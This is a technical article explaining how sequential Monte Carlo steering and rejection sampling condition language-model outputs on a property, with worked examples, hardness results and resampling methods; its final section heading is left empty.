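# Sequential Monte Carlo steering of language models, compared with rejection sampling

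## What it means to condition a language model on a property

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) steering makes a language model produce text with a required property, such as being a valid database query, without retraining the model. It extends several partial outputs in parallel, copying some and dropping others along the way. Rejection sampling, a simpler alternative, generates complete outputs and discards those that lack the property. Both methods target the same probability distribution over texts. Rejection sampling draws from it exactly but may take very long, while SMC approximates it. Users need to know what this distribution is to choose between the methods or judge their results.

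### How a language model assigns probability to text

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step a neural network takes the prompt and the tokens generated so far (the prefix) and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete output x, made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

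p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, and "cat" a probability of 0.05 after "The", then an output begins with "The cat" with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The product of a prefix's token probabilities is the probability that a complete output starts with that prefix. Here p means the model together with a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, so a different prompt gives a different p.

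### The target distribution

A property (often called a "constraint" in papers) is a test that a complete output passes or fails. Some requirements are matters of degree, so the general theory uses a potential Φ, a non-negative score on text. A pass-or-fail property is the case where Φ is 1 or 0. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) lists type-checking a program, running it on a test case and asking a second language model for a critique as possible sources of such scores. A user with several potentials multiplies them, so a zero from any one rules out the output.

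The target distribution is the model's own distribution reweighted by the potential:

target(x) = p(x)Φ(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(y)Φ(y) over all complete outputs y

Z, the normalising constant, makes the target's probabilities add up to 1. In the pass-or-fail case, it is also the acceptance rate, the probability that an unconstrained output has the property. If one output in 200 passes, Z is 0.005 and rejection sampling needs an average of 200 complete outputs for each one it keeps. With a graded score, Z is instead the average score of the model's outputs. The target is defined only if Z is finite and greater than zero. Z is always finite if the potential has an upper limit.

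The formula for the target is Bayes' rule, with p as the prior, Φ as the likelihood and the target as the posterior, which is why the literature speaks of "conditioning" a model on a property. If Φ is a pass-or-fail test, the target is the distribution of p's outputs given that they pass. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) use the same formula for potentials that score only finished text. These include classifiers of harmful output, which testers use to find a model's bad responses. They also note that every prompt has its own Z. A prompt that asks for the property may therefore make it much more common, but it also changes the target.

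The target divides the model's probability for every valid output by the same Z, so the ratios between those probabilities stay the same. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sentences, one saying that potatoes were first cultivated in South America and the other that they were first cultivated in Africa. If the model makes the South American sentence 100 times as likely, and both sentences satisfy the property, it is still 100 times as likely under the target. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a model assigns equal probability to 17 grammatical strings, so each must have probability 1/17 under the target. Conditioning therefore preserves what the model has learned about which valid answers are plausible, along with its mistakes. If the model had favoured Africa by 100 to 1, the target would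 too.

### A two-token example

In a small example of this reweighting, every output of the model has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The second is x with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, and is otherwise y. (Here x is a token, not a whole output.) The property is that the second token is x.

| Output | Model probability p | Has the property? | p × Φ | Target probability |
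|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | yes | 0.009 | 0.009 / 0.099 = 1/11 |
| Ay | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Bx | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 | yes | 0.090 | 0.090 / 0.099 = 10/11 |
| By | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 | no | 0 | 0 |

Z is 0.009 + 0.090 = 0.099, so about one unconstrained output in ten has the property. Bx is ten times as likely as Ax under both the model and the target. But the first token is A nine times in ten under the model and only one time in eleven under the target. The property depends only on the second token, and both A and B are permissible first tokens, so a sampler that follows the target has to choose B much more often than the model does, before any violation can appear.

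### Measuring the distance from the target

Papers in this field measure how far a sampler's outputs are from the target with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions r and s,

KL(r‖s) = the sum over all x of r(x) × log( r(x) / s(x) )

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if r ever produces something that s gives probability zero. KL(p‖target) is therefore infinite for an unconstrained model p that sometimes fails the test, but KL(target‖p) is finite. Kim and colleagues show that for a pass-or-fail property, KL(target‖p) equals −log Z, which is 2.31 nats in the two-token example and 13.8 nats when one output in a million satisfies the property.

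The divergence also gives a precise sense in which the target is the smallest change to the model that enforces the property. Let r be any distribution that produces only valid outputs. On those outputs p(x) is Z times target(x), and putting this into the definition gives

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖target) − log Z

The last term does not depend on r, so the left-hand side is smallest when KL(r‖target) is zero, that is, when r is the target. In the example, a sampler that always returned Ax would be 4.71 nats from the model, and one that always returned Bx would be 2.41 nats away. Both always satisfy the constraint, but both are further from the model than the target, which is 2.31 nats away.

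### Two other goals

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who wants a proof or a working program often needs just one good sample, rather than the whole target distribution. The paper defines constrained generation as producing any valid string that the model could have generated. This task is easier than sampling from the target, and a sampler that always returned Ax would accomplish it, but it can still be hard. In one of the paper's constructions, the model emits random bits, each bit decides whether to include a certain weight, and an output is valid if the included weights add up to a given total. Producing a valid string then solves the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

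Another possible goal is the most probable valid output, which in the example is always Bx. With real text, this goal can give poor results. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, searched hard for the most probable completion of "The Fed says" under the LLaMA-7b model and got "no", followed by the end of the text. Its log probability is −11.74, or about 1 in 125,000. Nearly all of the model's probability lies on longer completions, but it is divided among so many that none is individually more probable than the two-token answer. Sampling from the target avoids this bias towards short text because it draws long completions in proportion to their combined probability. It also returns different outputs on different runs, which is useful for generating a range of candidates or estimating how the model's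 probability is divided among valid answers.

### Why exact sampling is hard

Since p comes as a product of next-token probabilities, one might hope to write the target in the same form and sample from it left to right. Such a form exists. For a prefix s, let Φ*(s) be the average potential of the complete outputs that begin with s. For a pass-or-fail property this is simply the chance that the model, continuing from s, ends up with a valid output. After s, the target then gives the next token v the probability

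p(v | s) × Φ*(sv) / Φ*(s)

In the two-token example, Φ*(A) is 0.01, Φ*(B) is 0.9, and Φ* of the empty prefix is Z, or 0.099. The formula gives A a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099 = 1/11, which is the correct conditional probability. Token masking forbids only the tokens that would immediately break the constraint at each step. It does not use Φ*, so it generally samples from a different distribution.

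Φ* is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible continuation. The sum has two terms in the example, but about 10⁹⁴ for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to come. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a very simple property, that the text ends in the word "love". Even computing the probability of this property requires a sum over roughly all sequences of the given length. Quick access to each next-token probability does not help, because the network's predictions can depend on the entire prefix, and two prefixes that look alike may lead to quite different continuations.

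Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that this difficulty is real in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*. Their proof starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a model around it. The model first emits m random bits, which assign true or false to each variable. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model then ends the text; otherwise it emits one more token before ending. Every next-token probability in this model is quick to compute. If the property is that the text has exactly m + 1 tokens, counting the end marker, then Z is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ, so computing Z also counts the formula's solutions. Counting them is #P-hard, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists. Conditioning on the length of a text is therefore intractable, even though a program can easily check it. Pachet and Roy also prove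 that finding the most probable output is NP-hard, even with no constraint.

Training a next-token model to match the target does not work in general. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient next-token model can match the target for some models and quickly checkable properties. Their proof uses texts that contain a logic problem followed by a proposed solution, and the property is that the solution is correct. A next-token model of the target would begin only with solvable problems, so one could tell whether a problem has a solution from the probability the model gives it as an opening. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) cites a related result about numbers followed by their prime factors. A generator that keeps no hidden information between steps cannot produce such texts unless factoring is easy, although a program could easily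 produce them by picking the primes first and multiplying them.

These are worst-case results about models built to be difficult, and they do not show that conditioning an ordinary model on an ordinary JSON schema is nearly as hard. Requiring the text to start with a given phrase is easy for any model, because one can insert the phrase and let the model continue. If the model uses only a fixed number of previous words, as older n-gram models do, dynamic programming handles many constraints exactly. The theorems also concern only exact computation. They do not rule out good approximations of Φ*, and rejection sampling can still draw exact samples without computing Φ*, although each sample requires 1/Z complete outputs on average. For neural language models and general constraints, though, *GrammarRL* (2026) describes the exact conditional distribution as generally impractical to compute.

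### Where the method comes from

SMC is much older than language models. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) traces its foundations to a 1969 method called sequential importance sampling, and SMC itself to three groups working outside language research in the early 1990s. One group's paper was *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation* (Gordon, Salmond and Smith, 1993). To track a moving target from noisy readings of its direction, they represented its possible positions by a set of random samples, moved each sample forward, weighted it by its fit with the latest reading, and redrew the set in proportion to the weights. Statisticians came to call such algorithms particle filters. In language processing, *A Particle Filter algorithm for Bayesian Wordsegmentation* (Börschinger and Johnson, 2011) used one to divide unsegmented text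 into words. *Neural Particle Smoothing for Sampling from Conditional Sequence Models* (Lin and Eisner, 2018) used one to label the symbols of a string, with a network that read the string from right to left to estimate what was still to come. Lew and colleagues applied SMC to large language models in 2023, called this SMC steering, and released a programming library for it. Zhao and colleagues then trained networks to estimate the future value of a prefix, and Loula and colleagues used SMC to generate Python code, database queries and molecules.

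## Generating complete outputs and discarding failures

Rejection sampling needs only a model that generates complete outputs and a program that tests them. It works as follows:

1. Draw a complete output x from the model.
2. If x has the property, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise discard all of x and go back to step 1.

Each output drawn in step 1 is called a draft. In practice, the user sets a maximum length and counts any draft that reaches it as a failure, so the target includes only valid outputs shorter than this limit.

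### Why an accepted output is an exact draw

A draft is x, and passes, with probability p(x)Φ(x), where Φ(x) is 1 or 0. Summed over all outputs, this gives the acceptance rate Z. The procedure returns x on draft k if the first k − 1 drafts fail and draft k is x, which has probability (1 − Z)ᵏ⁻¹ × p(x)Φ(x). Adding up over all k gives

P(return x) = p(x)Φ(x) × (1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …) = p(x)Φ(x) / Z

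which is the target. The proof assumes nothing about how the model or the test works, so it also covers the worst-case constructions of the previous section. In those cases the difficulty reappears as a very large number of drafts.

Keeping the good beginning of a failed draft and redrawing only the token that broke it would save work, but it changes the distribution. In the two-token example, suppose the program keeps the first token and redraws the second until it is x. It then returns Ax nine times in ten, because the model starts with A nine times in ten, whereas the target gives Ax a probability of only one in eleven. Discarding the whole draft ensures that outputs starting with B appear as often as they should under the target.

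### How many drafts it takes

Let E be the expected number of drafts. The program always makes one, and with probability 1 − Z it fails and starts again from the same position, so E = 1 + (1 − Z)E, which gives E = 1/Z. In the two-token example, this is 1/0.099, or about 10.1 drafts. The number varies widely between runs. Half finish within about seven drafts, and a few take several times as many.

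If a draft from p is accepted with probability Z, the expected number of drafts is 1/Z. This equals the exponential of KL(target‖p), because target(x)/p(x) is 1/Z for every output that the target can produce. A divergence of 2.31 nats therefore requires about 10 drafts on average, and one of 10 nats requires about 22,000. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the same relation for drawing a single token.

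The probability Z that a draft satisfies a constraint also determines how much the constraint can improve the model. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, study the constraint that text must be split into tokens the way the tokenizer would split it, as all training text is. They prove that conditioning on this constraint brings the model closer to the true distribution of text by exactly −log Z. The argument works for any property that real text always has. Each bit of improvement doubles the number of drafts needed, so rejection sampling needs the fewest drafts for the constraints that correct the model least.

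Rejection sampling may need only a few drafts per valid output, or too many to be practical. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,034 questions from Spider, a benchmark that asks for database queries. Rejection sampling needed 2.06 drafts per syntactically valid query. For molecules of a given chemical class, it needed 793 drafts to collect 100 different valid ones. For XML files meant to test a parser, with no grammar in the prompt, 2,000 drafts did not yield 100 valid files. Some properties are rarer still. GPT-2 mentions "Wikileaks" in about one output in 10,000, according to *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021).

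Rejection sampling needs many more drafts for long outputs because small risks of failure accumulate. In a program-synthesis task, Parys and colleagues found that the model often put 2–8% of its probability on tokens that broke the grammar. If an output had 100 such positions with independent risks, rejection sampling would need about 7.5 drafts on average at a 2% risk per position, and about 4,200 at 8%.

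An average acceptance rate over many prompts can also understate the number of drafts needed. Suppose Z is 0.9 for half of a user's prompts and 0.01 for the other half. The average Z is 0.455, which would imply about two drafts per output, but the true average is 51 drafts, nearly all of them for the hard prompts. Results from Lipkin and colleagues suggest that such variation is common. In their pattern-matching benchmark, a single draft matched the required pattern 57% of the time. If every pattern had that acceptance rate, ten drafts would contain a match 99.98% of the time. The measured figure was 78%, so the acceptance rate must have been far lower for a sizable share of the patterns.

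### Working with a fixed budget

Few users can wait indefinitely, so most generate a fixed number M of drafts and keep those that pass. Lipkin and colleagues call this Sample-Verify. At least one draft passes with probability 1 − (1 − Z)ᴹ. In the two-token example, the expected number of drafts needed is almost exactly ten, but at least one of ten drafts passes only 64.7% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 29 drafts. For small Z, a 95% chance requires about 3/Z drafts.

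If at least one output passes within M attempts, the first to pass is still an exact draw from the target. Stopping the sum in the proof after M terms multiplies the probability of every valid output by the same factor, which cancels when conditioning on at least one output passing. Choosing at random among the passing outputs also gives an exact draw, but choosing the one with the highest score does not, and turns the method into a form of best-of-N.

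"First" here has to mean first in an order fixed in advance. A program that runs many drafts in parallel and returns whichever valid one finishes soonest favours short outputs. A time limit that cuts off unfinished drafts has the same effect. The program can avoid this bias by limiting the number and length of drafts and letting every draft in the batch finish before choosing.

If all M drafts fail, rejection sampling returns nothing, so the user can see that it failed. An approximate sampler may instead return valid text from a distribution far from the target, with no sign of the error. But if a user runs many prompts and drops the ones that failed, the remaining collection over-represents easy prompts, even though each output is an exact draw for its own prompt.

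The fraction of the batch's M drafts that pass is also an estimate of Z, and it is right on average. If none pass, Z is probably below 3/M. Stopping at the first pass and dividing one by the number of drafts gives a poor estimate. In the two-token example, it averages 0.25, while the true value is 0.099. Lipkin and colleagues apply a standard correction to token draws, and it works equally well for whole outputs. If the program continues until k drafts pass, with k at least 2, and this takes T drafts, then (k − 1)/(T − 1) is right on average.

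### Stopping a draft as soon as it has failed

Many drafts break a constraint before they are complete. If a grammar allows only sums such as 1+0+1, a draft that begins 0++ has already failed. Lipkin and colleagues use a JSON parser that reads text as it arrives and catches some violations before the document is complete. A program with such a checker can abandon a failed draft at once and start a new one.

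The outputs keep exactly the same distribution, because the program abandons only drafts that it would have rejected anyway. For the same reason, the acceptance rate per draft is still Z and the expected number of drafts is still 1/Z. Only the length of the failures changes. Each accepted output comes with 1/Z − 1 failures on average, so

expected tokens = length of a valid output + (1/Z − 1) × tokens spent on each failure

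where both lengths are averages. Suppose that Z is 0.01 and complete drafts run to 200 tokens. Without early stopping, each accepted output costs 20,000 tokens. If the checker catches failures after 20 tokens on average, it costs 2,180.

The checker can miss violations, since the final test will still catch them, but it must never reject a prefix that could lead to a valid output. Doing so would silently remove valid outputs from the distribution. How much computation early stopping saves depends on how early violations can be detected. Parys and colleagues give the example of a constraint that requires a particular token at position 20, which no draft can violate before it has 19 tokens. In the two-token example, early stopping saves nothing because both first tokens are allowed.

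### When the potential is a graded score

With a graded potential Φ, the program accepts each draft x at random with probability Φ(x)/B, where B is an upper bound on Φ. The probability of generating x and accepting it is then p(x)Φ(x)/B. The constant B cancels in the proof, so the result is again an exact draw from the target, and the expected number of drafts is B/Z. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.2, the program needs five drafts on average. A user who knew only that scores never exceed 10 would need an average of 50 drafts for the same distribution.

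Drafts can also come from a different distribution q, such as the same model with a prompt that asks for the property. A new prompt changes the target, as the previous section noted, but here the program can correct for that by scoring each draft with p(x)Φ(x)/q(x). It then needs an upper bound on this ratio, which is often unknown and may not exist. Eikema and colleagues give an example with no upper bound, in which the target and the drafts follow Poisson distributions with means of 11 and 10. The ratio at a count of x is 1.1ˣ/e, which grows without limit as x increases.

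Quasi-rejection sampling chooses some B anyway and accepts every draft that scores above it. The program then treats all scores above B as equal to B, so outputs that score above B appear too rarely. Suppose that 99% of drafts score 1 and 1% score 100. Under the target distribution, the high-scoring outputs make up 50%. With B = 100, the program reproduces this share but needs about 50 drafts per output. With B = 10, it needs only about nine, but the high-scoring share falls to 9%.

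Eikema and colleagues prove that this error, measured by total variation distance, is at most the probability under the target that an output scores above B. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. In the example, the limit is 0.50 and the actual error is 0.41. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) bases its analysis of best-of-N on a related measure, the target probability lost by capping the ratio.

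In one experiment, Eikema and colleagues set a target of biographies that were all about scientists, half of them women. GPT-2 fine-tuned on biographies wrote about scientists 1.8% of the time and about women 7.5% of the time. They drew drafts from a model trained to approximate the target, and 69% of these were about scientists and 27% about women. Accepting one draft in ten raised these figures to 99.7% and 44.8%, with an estimated total variation distance of 0.27 from the target. Accepting one in a thousand raised them to 99.8% and 49.5%. Users can therefore get closer to the target by discarding more drafts, and can estimate how close they are.

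However, those estimates are calculated from the drafts, so they can fail to account for outputs that haven't been drafted. In the example with scores of 1 and 100, there is a 37% chance that 100 drafts include no high score. A user who set B to the highest score seen so far would then choose 1, accept every draft and estimate an error of zero.

### When rejection sampling is the better choice

Rejection sampling for a pass-or-fail property has almost nothing to tune. Parys and colleagues point out that SMC users must choose a number of particles and have no principled way to tell whether they have chosen enough. Accepted outputs are also independent, whereas SMC particles can share a beginning because resampling copies them. Independence matters to someone who wants many varied outputs or an estimate of how often valid outputs have some further feature.

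The drafts are independent, so they are easy to generate in parallel. In the five benchmarks of Lipkin and colleagues, generating and checking ten drafts took 2.6 to 4.3 times as long as generating one, because the GPU processed them together.

Whether these advantages decide the choice of method depends mainly on Z. An SMC run with N particles generates roughly N outputs' worth of tokens, however common the property is. If a user wants one output and 1/Z is well below N, rejection sampling generates fewer tokens and is exact. On the Spider queries, Parys and colleagues counted ten generations per query for an SMC method with ten particles, compared with 2.06 drafts for rejection sampling. At an acceptance rate of one in 10,000, SMC generates fewer tokens, because rejection sampling with 200-token drafts would use two million tokens per output.

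Some properties can be checked only in finished text, such as whether a program gives the right answer or a proof is complete. Rejection sampling handles these without modification. SMC gains its advantage by dropping poor prefixes early, so it needs some signal from partial text. Loula and colleagues argue that such a signal is often available long before the end, and that methods that wait for complete outputs waste it. Where there is no such signal, resampling cannot favor better prefixes, and both methods need a lot of computation when Z is small.

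Exact samples are also useful for checking other samplers. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) call rejection sampling impractical for complex constraints but use it as the ground truth for judging SMC on function calls, where a model must write a request to another program in a fixed format. Zhao and colleagues show that SMC gives lower bounds on log Z, and that a single exact sample from the target also allows an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds limits how far the sampler can be from the target. Rejection sampling may therefore be worth running on a few requests even when it is impractical to run on all of them.

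## Running sequential Monte Carlo step by step

Rejection sampling keeps or discards whole outputs, whereas SMC gives every partial output a numerical weight and uses the weights to decide which ones to continue. The weights come from importance sampling, a simpler method that works on complete outputs.

### Importance sampling

An importance sampler draws N complete outputs from a proposal q, which may be the model itself or any other distribution whose probabilities the program can compute. Each output x gets the importance weight

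w(x) = p(x)Φ(x) / q(x)

Weights are small for outputs that q produces too often relative to the target and large for those it produces too rarely. The proposal q must be able to produce every output that the target can, because weighting can't correct for an output that never appears. The program then picks one of the N outputs with probability proportional to its weight and returns it.

The average of the N weights is an unbiased estimate of Z for any N, because the expected weight of a single draw is the sum of q(x) × p(x)Φ(x)/q(x) over all outputs. The q(x) cancels and leaves the sum of p(x)Φ(x), which is Z.

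If q is the model and the property is pass-or-fail, every weight is 1 or 0. The program picks at random among the outputs that pass. This is rejection sampling with a fixed budget, and it gives an exact draw. With other proposals, the result is usually only approximate. In the two-token example, suppose q chooses A or B with equal probability and then always writes x. The weight of Ax is 0.009/0.5 = 0.018, and that of Bx is 0.090/0.5 = 0.18. Under the target, Bx has probability 0.91. A program that draws only one output must return it, so it returns Bx half the time. With two outputs it returns Bx 70% of the time, and with ten outputs 89%. In all three cases, the expected average weight is 0.099, the true Z.

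Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove a general result that the estimate of Z is unbiased (right on average) for any number of draws, while the distribution of the returned output is biased for any finite number but approaches the target as the number grows. They also cite a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis that a good approximation needs a number of draws exponential in KL(target‖q), where q is the proposal. For a pass-or-fail property with q equal to the model, this is about 1/Z draws, the same as in rejection sampling, so importance sampling needs a proposal closer to the target than the model is. Importance sampling also computes its weights only after the outputs are complete, too late to save any work on them.

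### Splitting the weight into one factor per token

SMC weighs unfinished text using a score ψ(s) for every prefix s, called a twist. The simplest twist for a pass-or-fail property is a checker that gives 1 until it finds a violation and 0 from then on. More informative twists estimate the chance that a prefix will lead to a valid output. The empty prefix scores 1, and a complete output x scores its potential, Φ(x). McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, add that a prefix may score zero only if all its completions have a potential of zero, since SMC will never return to that prefix.

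The importance weight of a complete output of n tokens is then a product of n factors:

p(x)Φ(x) / q(x) = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ

gₜ = [ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ] × [ ψ(x₁ … xₜ) / ψ(x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ]

The first ratios multiply to p(x)/q(x). In the product of the second ratios, each intermediate score appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these cancel and leave the last score, Φ(x), divided by the first, which is 1. The program can therefore update the weight after each token and still finish with the importance weight of the whole output. If q is the model, the first ratio is always 1, so with a pass-or-fail checker the factor is 1 while the prefix is acceptable and 0 once it is not.

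### The algorithm

1. Start with N particles. Each is an empty prefix with weight 1.
2. Extend: for each unfinished particle, draw a next token from q.
3. Reweight: multiply the particle's weight by the factor gₜ for that token.
4. Resample: draw N times with replacement from the current particles, with probability proportional to weight. The N draws replace the old set, and each gets the average of the old weights.
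5. Repeat from step 2 until every particle has ended its text.
6. Pick one particle with probability proportional to weight and return it.

Finished particles stay in the set and compete with unfinished ones during resampling. If all the weights are zero after step 3, the run fails and returns nothing. Resampling in step 4 moves computation from poor prefixes to good ones, and without it the procedure is importance sampling.

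Users of GenLM Control, a Python library for SMC, supply two functions, one that scores prefixes and one that scores complete outputs. McCurdy and colleagues used it to make small models practise particular constructions with learners of English, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in -ing. Their prefix function is a quick text search that reduces a penalty once "enjoy" appears. Their other function parses the complete sentence to confirm that the right kind of verb goes with "enjoy". The text search runs at every step, while the slower parse runs only once per particle. The last weight factor divides out the prefix score, so a rough search does not change the target distribution. McCurdy and colleagues got rejection sampling from the same program by making the prefix function accept everything.

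### Intermediate targets

After t steps, the weighted particles approximate the intermediate target for step t. This is a distribution over prefixes of length t and outputs that have already ended, in which each text s has probability proportional to p(s)ψ(s). The final intermediate target is the real target, because ψ equals Φ on complete outputs.

Resampling brings the particles closer to the current intermediate target, which helps only if that target resembles the final target's distribution over the tokens generated so far. In the two-token example, a checker gives both A and B a score of 1, since neither breaks the constraint. The intermediate target after one token is therefore the model's own distribution, which gives A a probability of 0.9. If the proposal chooses A or B evenly, a particle that starts with A has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and one that starts with B has a weight of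 0.2. Resampling now would copy the particles that start with A and drop most of those that start with B, although the final target gives sequences starting with B a probability of 10/11. With ten particles, the program returns Bx 60% of the time if it resamples after the first token and 89% of the time if it doesn't.

The ideal score is Φ*, the average potential of a prefix's completions. When ψ = Φ*, each intermediate target is exactly the distribution of prefixes under the final target.

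### Why the estimate of Z is unbiased

Resampling changes which prefixes the program holds, but on average it leaves the weight on each prefix the same. If a particle has weight w and the total weight is W, its expected number of copies is Nw/W. Each copy gets weight W/N, so the expected total weight of the copies is w. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) uses this property to show that SMC's estimate of Z, written Ẑ, stays unbiased. As in importance sampling, Ẑ is the average weight at the end of the run.

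When the program resamples after every step, Ẑ is also the product of the average factors at each step. With q equal to the model and a pass-or-fail checker, Ẑ is the product of the fractions of particles that survive each check. Zhao and colleagues explain that each average estimates the ratio of the normalising constants of two successive intermediate targets, so the product estimates the last constant, Z. The result holds for any number of particles and any proposal and twist that satisfy the conditions above. A poor twist makes Ẑ vary more between runs but does not change its average.

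Sometimes the goal is to estimate Z itself. In *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, a program rewrites a language model's output into another form, and Z is the probability that the rewritten text starts with a given string.

### Why a returned output is only approximately from the target

The probability that a run returns x is the expected ratio of the weight on x to the total weight. The numerator and denominator are each correct on average, but the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. A run with only poor candidates has a low total weight but still returns one output, just as a good run does. In the example with two draws from q, a quarter of runs contain only Ax and a quarter contain only Bx. The Bx runs have ten times the total weight of the Ax runs, but they also return only one output each.

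A second round of rejection can correct this. If Ẑ never exceeds some number B, the program can keep a run's output with probability Ẑ/B and otherwise start again. The total weight then cancels, and each run returns x with probability p(x)Φ(x)/B, so the accepted output is an exact draw. When q is the model and both the property and the checker are pass-or-fail, B = 1 always works. But the program then needs 1/Z runs on average, each with N particles, which takes more computation than rejection sampling.

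Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse a version with a smaller B that Ẑ rarely exceeds. They prove that the error falls exponentially as N grows if the prefix scores are within a constant factor of Φ* for every prefix and no single token raises Φ* by more than a constant factor. For ordinary SMC with the model as proposal, their upper bound on the total variation distance from the target falls only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many particles. The bound also grows with the number of steps.

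Perfect prefix scores do not remove the error. Golowich and colleagues show that SMC can need on the order of √H particles for an output of H steps, even when ψ equals Φ*. This happens because a particle's chance of survival depends on the weights of the other particles that happen to be in the set.

Ẑ also helps measure the error. Its expected value is Z, so the expected value of log Ẑ is at most log Z. Lew and colleagues note that the gap between these two values is an upper bound on the KL divergence from SMC's output distribution to the target. With a single draw from q in the two-token example, log Ẑ averages −2.87 and log Z is −2.31. The gap is 0.55 nats, which in this case equals the divergence.

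Instead of drawing the final output by weight, McCurdy and colleagues take the particle with the highest weight. This resembles best-of-N and need not approach the target distribution, even as the number of particles grows. To measure accuracy, Chan and colleagues add up the normalised weights of all the correct outputs. The sum estimates how often a single weighted draw would be correct, with less noise than making the draw.

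### When to resample

Resampling loses some good prefixes by chance, so many programs do it only when the weights have become uneven. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

Four equal weights give an effective sample size of 4, and if only one of the four is above zero, it is 1. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1/0.52 = 1.92, so by this measure the four particles count as about two. With a pass-or-fail checker, q equal to the model, and equal weights beforehand, the effective sample size is the number of particles that pass. It depends only on the weights, so four equally weighted copies of the same text also count as four.

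The threshold for resampling varies. Loula and colleagues give N/3 as an example, GenLM Control uses N/2 by default, and Chan and colleagues used 0.9N in their experiments. For the four weights above, these thresholds are 1.33, 2 and 3.6, so the second and third would trigger resampling but the first would not. *ReSight-SMC* (2026) proves that the estimate of Z stays unbiased when resampling depends on the effective sample size in this way. Without resampling, the weights become more unequal until a single particle dominates, but *Sampling for Quality* (2026) warns that resampling can reduce the diversity of the particles.

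### How to resample

Step 4 makes N independent draws, which is called multinomial resampling. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that this can drop a particle with a fairly high weight by chance. With 20 equally weighted particles, each has a 36% chance of being dropped.

Systematic resampling reduces this noise. It lays the particles end to end along a line, giving each a length proportional to its weight, and places N evenly spaced points on the line, all shifted by the same random offset. Each point adds one copy of the particle it lands on. With four particles, one with a weight of 0.7 always gets two or three copies, and if all four weights are equal, each particle gets exactly one copy. Stratified resampling instead divides the line into N equal intervals and puts one random point in each.

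In practice these schemes perform about equally well, according to *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*. Systematic resampling is often preferred because it is the easiest to program. But the paper proves an advantage over independent draws for every set of weights only for stratified and residual resampling, not for systematic resampling. Residual resampling first gives each particle the whole-number part of its expected number of copies, then allocates the remaining places at random.

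Lew and colleagues avoid copying particles during resampling. Their program makes K clones of every unfinished particle and draws a next token separately for each clone. It then selects N of the resulting particles without replacement. It always keeps those with the largest weights and chooses the rest at random, raising the weights of the randomly chosen particles to make up for those it drops.

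Suppose four candidates have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the program can keep only two. It always keeps the first, whose weight stays at 0.7, and one of the other three chosen at random, whose weight becomes 0.3. Two independent draws would select the first candidate twice 49% of the time. The scheme resembles beam search, which keeps the most probable prefixes at each step, but its random choices and adjusted weights keep the estimate of Z unbiased. Some repetition is still possible because two clones can draw the same token.

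### Steps longer than a token

A step can span several tokens. In one of their experiments, Loula and colleagues used a language model to generate Python programs line by line. The algorithm extended every particle to the end of a line before reweighting and resampling. This compares particles at similar stages, whereas after a fixed number of tokens one might be halfway through an expression that another has just completed. It also suits checks that need a complete statement, such as running the code so far on a test case.

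Lew and colleagues describe another kind of step for filling the blanks in "To tell the truth, every[BLANK] he[BLANK] to[BLANK] another[BLANK]". Each step writes a random number of tokens into one blank and then appends the next piece of the given sentence. The weight depends on the probability the model assigns to that piece after the words in the blank, so fillers that lead naturally into the rest of the sentence tend to be kept.

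### Writing the task as a program

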